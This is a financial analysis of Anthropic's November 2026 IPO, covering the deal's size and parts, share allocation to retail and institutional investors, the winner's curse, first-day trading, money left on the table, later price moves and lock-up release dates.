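On 10 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the next day that investors had already ordered several times the number of shares on offer. Very large orders made up most of the demand.

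Some early investors were already trying to profit from the IPO. The broker JonesTrading was marketing a block of up to $500 million of stock for 3% to 5% more than the eventual IPO price. At an IPO price of $83, buyers would have paid $85.49 to $87.15 a share. Anthropic said it didn't recognize transfers it hadn't approved.

Anthropic and its banks then raised both the price and the number of shares. On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering would be 980 million shares at $83 each. The price was above the range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale came to $81.3 billion, 26% more than the maximum under the 10 November terms.

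### What the $81.3 billion includes

Published figures for the size of the deal range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on what they include. The table lists each part separately, using the final numbers Anthropic (2026) gave on 20 November.

| Part of the deal | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares, as priced on 18 November | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
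| Existing shares | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The founders |
| **IPO as priced** | **980 million** | **$81.3 billion** | |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| **Whole IPO** | **1,127 million** | **$93.5 billion** | |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| **Everything** | **1,440.3 million** | **$119.5 billion** | |

Anthropic identifies the sellers of existing shares only as "certain selling stockholders". Dina had reported that the seven founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock, which matches the value of 23.6 million shares at $74, the middle of the original range. At $83, they got $1.96 billion. Their sales are included in the $81.3 billion and made up about 2% of the shares in the IPO. The Information had reported in August that existing shareholders would be allowed to sell in the offering under a planned arrangement,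 but hardly anyone except the founders seems to have done so.

The private placement was a separate sale to seven companies that make chips or sell computing power: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as everyone else and received non-voting Class N stock. Retail investors could not take part. Including the placement, individuals bought less than 12% of the stock sold that week, rather than 15%.

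Banks usually sell more shares in an IPO than the base offering contains, in this case up to 15% more. If the price falls below the offer price, they can buy the extra shares back on the exchange, which supports the price. If the price holds up, they use the underwriters' option to take the extra shares from the company instead. Anthropic's banks had used the whole option by 20 November, the second day of trading, so they no longer needed to buy those shares back when the stock fell below $83 the following week. One common source of support was therefore probably missing.

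### Who received shares

The 15% figure comes from 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026), a one-line, unsourced report by a Chinese financial news outlet. It is plausible, since it falls within the 20% limit that Anthropic was considering. The 15% could refer to the 980 million shares priced on 18 November or to all 1,127 million, so individuals bought between $12.2 billion and $14.0 billion of stock. They had bought about $15 billion in SpaceX's smaller IPO.

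Investors in Europe, Australia and Japan could also apply, according to Dina. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told applicants on its IPO website that they would learn their allocation on the first day of trading and that no one was guaranteed shares.

Robinhood received what its chief brokerage officer, Steven Quirk, called a decent allocation, but its customers had asked for far more. He said every customer who wanted Anthropic shares got at least one. A single share cost $83, so his statement is little evidence of how large orders fared. Few people have published how much of their order was filled, but the blogger behind Financial Samurai reported getting 4.6% of his.

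More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied for shares got none, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). In SpaceX's IPO, about a third of applicants got none. The banks favored American institutions, and European ones did especially badly. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at La Financière de l'Échiquier in France, said it was always hard for European investors to get shares in a US IPO, and harder still in one this popular.

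Institutions as a group still bought about 85% of the shares, so individuals did not do better than professionals overall. The banks seem to have concentrated those shares among fewer buyers, while brokers divided the retail allocation among a great many customers. A small fund manager in Paris may have received less than a Robinhood customer in Ohio, but a large American fund received far more than either.

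### The winner's curse

The economist Kevin Rock gave a reason to worry more about getting all the shares one asked for in an IPO than about getting few. *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) assumes that some investors know what a company is worth and others don't. The informed investors order heavily when the offer price is too low and stay away when it is too high. The uninformed investors can't tell the difference, so they apply for both kinds of IPO. They get all the shares they asked for in the overpriced ones, but only a fraction in the underpriced ones, because there they compete with the informed investors.

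This is an example of the winner's curse, in which winning something is a sign of having paid too much for it. Suppose an investor orders $1,000 of stock in each of ten IPOs. Five rise 20% on the first day and five fall 10%. If the broker fills every order, the investor makes $1,000 on the first five and loses $500 on the rest. If the broker fills only a tenth of each order for the IPOs that rise, but fills the others in full, the investor makes $100 and loses $500, a net loss of $400 even though the ten IPOs rose 5% on average.

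Let q be the proportion of IPOs that rise, u the gain on those, d the loss on the others, and f the part of an order that the investor gets in an IPO that rises. The average profit per dollar ordered is

q × f × u − (1 − q) × d

With the numbers above, the investor breaks even only if f is at least 50%. Rock concluded that companies have to set their offer prices too low on average. Otherwise uninformed investors would keep losing money and eventually stop applying. Companies need these investors because informed investors can't buy every new issue on their own.

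Anthropic's IPO resembles the good IPOs in Rock's model, in which a small allocation comes with a first-day profit. Institutions ordered several times the number of shares available, brokers cut back retail orders, and the stock rose 17% on the first day. SpaceX's IPO followed the same pattern, with a first-day rise of 19%.

The way the banks handed out Anthropic's shares fits Rock's model less well, because he assumed that informed and uninformed investors have the same chance of having an order filled. The underwriters chose which institutions got shares and turned most of them away, while Robinhood gave every interested customer something. The curse matters more for people who place large orders. A broker that gives everyone a few shares protects its smallest customers from it, because someone who wants only five shares may get all five in a popular IPO as well as in an unpopular one,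 as small British investors did with SpaceX.

The institutions may also not have been well informed. Some probably ordered shares because they expected other people to want them, and within four trading days the market price was below what the institutions had paid.

Two popular IPOs aren't enough to measure what the winner's curse costs investors, because the losses come from unpopular ones. But investors may have picked up a bad habit of ordering more stock than they want. Someone who wants $5,000 of stock and expects to get 5% of the order might ask for $100,000. If institutions stay away from the next big AI listing, the broker could fill the whole order. Some brokers ask customers to confirm again after pricing, so those customers can withdraw if they notice by then that demand is weak.

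### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 around midday on 19 November, 34% above the offer price. They reached $115.10, fell below $92.80, and closed at $97.17. Anyone who bought at the open was down 13% by the end of the day.

Vanda Research estimated late that afternoon that individuals' purchases and sales would total $700 million to $800 million, with purchases exceeding sales by $50 million to $60 million. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) gives a total of $772 million, which Reuters reported as the most for any IPO debut since Vanda's records began in 2012. SpaceX's total was $669 million.

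The record partly reflects the size of the company. First-day retail trading came to about 0.9% of the money raised at pricing in both the Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs. Net retail buying of Anthropic was only about half of SpaceX's $118 million. Viraj Patel of Vanda said individuals were trading the stock in both directions, not just buying it.

If individuals traded $772 million in total and bought a net $55 million, they bought about $414 million of stock and sold about $359 million. Those sales equaled at most 3% of the shares that individuals had received in the IPO, so nearly all of them kept their shares that day, as most had with SpaceX. Individuals also had little effect on the price, since their trades made up less than 1% of the day's volume of about 857 million shares, worth roughly $85 billion.

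Patel also found that individuals sold other AI stocks to pay for Anthropic. They sold AMD most heavily, after the short seller Hunterbrook Capital announced a bet against it, and almost stopped buying Nvidia. This supports the idea that some holders of VCX and DXYZ sold those funds to buy ANT, though Patel's data covered individual stocks, not funds.

Most people did not buy Anthropic shares on the first day. Vanguard, the fund company, told Almazora that 0.2% of its self-directed investors did, compared with 0.5% for SpaceX.

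| Vanguard's self-directed investors | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on the first day | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Median purchase | about $1,950 | about $2,150 |
| Median share of the buyer's portfolio | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Buyers who put in more than half their portfolio | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Anthropic traded for only part of the day, which may explain some of the difference. Vanguard is also best known for low-cost index funds, so its customers are probably more cautious than Robinhood's. Even so, the figures count against reports of a retail frenzy. A small number of active traders can set a record for trading volume while almost everyone else ignores the stock. About one in 45 buyers put more than half of their portfolio into Anthropic within hours of its going public.

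### The $20 billion left on the table

When a stock rises on its first day, the company could in theory have sold its shares for more. Researchers call the difference "money left on the table" and calculate it by multiplying the number of shares by the first-day rise. Anthropic's stock rose $14.17 a share on its first day. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, Jay Ritter puts the money left on the table at roughly $20 billion, the most ever.

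| Part of the deal | Shares | Left on the table |
|---|---|---|
| IPO as priced | 980 million | $13.9 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $2.1 billion |
| Private placement | 313 million | $4.4 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $20.4 billion |

This is a record only if the private placement is included. Without it, Anthropic left $16.0 billion on the table. SpaceX, whose shares rose $25.95 on the first day, left $16.6 billion, counting its own underwriters' option.

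Tully says the money went to big institutions, "privileged retail investors" and the banks, which can expect commissions from grateful clients. Individuals made $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion of the first-day gain. Anthropic's existing shareholders paid for the gain by giving up a larger part of the company than they had to. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic could have raised the same amount with about 207 million fewer shares, or 1.5% of the total after the IPO.

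Tully suggests that an auction would have raised more. That may be true, but Tully assumes that investors would have bought all 1.44 billion shares at $97.17. On 24 November they weren't willing to pay even $83. With that day's closing price, the same calculation shows that Anthropic received about $1.6 billion more than its shares were worth, and with the 3 December close, about $55 billion less. Because the price was so unstable, the first-day figure isn't good evidence that the banks made a mistake.

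The banks earned about $550 million, or 0.676% of the IPO as priced. Ritter said that this and SpaceX's 0.666% were the two lowest percentages he had ever seen. At 0.676%, raising the offer price by a dollar a share would have earned the banks less than $7 million in total, so they had more to gain from keeping their clients happy.

### Two buyers since the listing

The table follows an investor who received shares at $83 and one who bought at the open. The low in the week of 23 November and the close on 30 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last price comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The figure for 3 December is calculated back from the percentage fall reported in that article.

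| Date in 2026 | Price | Bought at $83 | Bought at $111.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17.1% | −12.9% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6.4% | −20.8% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1.3% | −26.5% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11.0% | −33.8% |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +10.7% | −17.6% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28.3% | −4.5% |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% | +9% |
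| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +37.9% | +2.6% |

Much of the early drop in Anthropic's share price had little to do with the company. On 20 November, Nvidia and AMD shares each fell more than 13%, while Anthropic's fell about 9%. The S&P 500 was then 10% below its October peak.

Anthropic's stock recovered faster than it had fallen. It rose 15.9% on 30 November and another 8.3% on 3 December, when it closed at a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The next morning it touched $124.17, then dropped back to $114.44 within minutes of the market opening. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8% that day, partly because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Anthropic may have avoided the worst of the decline, since KraneShares' early-December list values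 AGIX's Anthropic shares at $126 each, more than the stock had reached by that morning.

Investors who followed the advice to avoid the first few weeks got mixed results. Rob Hackel, who runs the brokerage RF Lafferty, told Reuters that nobody needed to buy "on the first trade". Those who waited until 24 November paid 27% less than buyers at the open, but those who waited until 3 December paid about 9% more. With SpaceX, waiting had remained advantageous for longer.

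The offer price made little difference to most people who wanted a large holding. Someone who asked for 100 shares, got five at $83 and bought the other 95 at the open would have paid an average of $110.08 a share, only $1.42 less than if they had received none. They would have been down 25.6% on 24 November and up 4% on the morning of 4 December. The offer price mattered a lot to people who wanted only a few shares and to institutions that received millions.

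Investors who got shares couldn't always sell them freely. Fidelity's 15-day rule against flipping, or selling soon after an IPO, applied until about 4 December. Waiting helped its customers, because by then the price was well above the first day's close. Robinhood counts any sale within 30 days as flipping and may bar the customer from IPOs for 60 days. SoFi and E\*TRADE warn that flipping may count against the customer later. Schwab had no rule against flipping Anthropic shares.

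Two weeks of prices are a weak basis for judging the investment. Terrats (2026), a technology executive whose company builds its products on Claude, argues in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that first-day buyers who believe in the company have no reason to feel cheated. But he also notes that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offer price a year later. An investor who paid $111.50 needs Anthropic to do considerably better than that group, while one who paid $83 had a 27% cushion against a loss on the morning of 4 December.

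### When other shareholders can sell

The IPO put only about 8.4% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares on the market. Other shareholders agreed to lock-ups that end in stages, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the dates from the prospectus. The last column adds the newly released shares to the 1.127 billion sold in the IPO.

| Date | Shares released, at most | Total free to trade, at most |
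|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | about 4.5 billion |

Further releases follow over the rest of the year, roughly every two weeks after each set of results. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that don't exist yet because they depend on stock options and convertible notes.

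Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their combined holdings as soon as trading began. Ritter told Tully that Anthropic was unique in letting holders sell so much stock immediately, and that the extra supply might smooth out early trading. It isn't clear that it did, since the price moved by more than $22 within hours. Nobody outside the company knows how many shares the eligible holders sold under this provision.

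Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expected the growing supply to weigh on the price. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, had warned before the IPO that later releases could contribute to a wider market fall. The first release, on 15 December, is worth about $35 billion at $114.44 a share and equals around a third of the first day's trading volume. If many holders sell at once, the price could fall sharply.

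But investors have known these dates since November, and those who expect the price to fall can sell beforehand, as they probably did with VCX. Many of Anthropic's holders, including large ones such as Amazon and Google, may also prefer to keep their stock.

Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. Funds that track the index will have to own the stock, which should create new demand six days after the first release. That Monday is also the first trading day on which Robinhood's IPO customers can sell without risking a ban.
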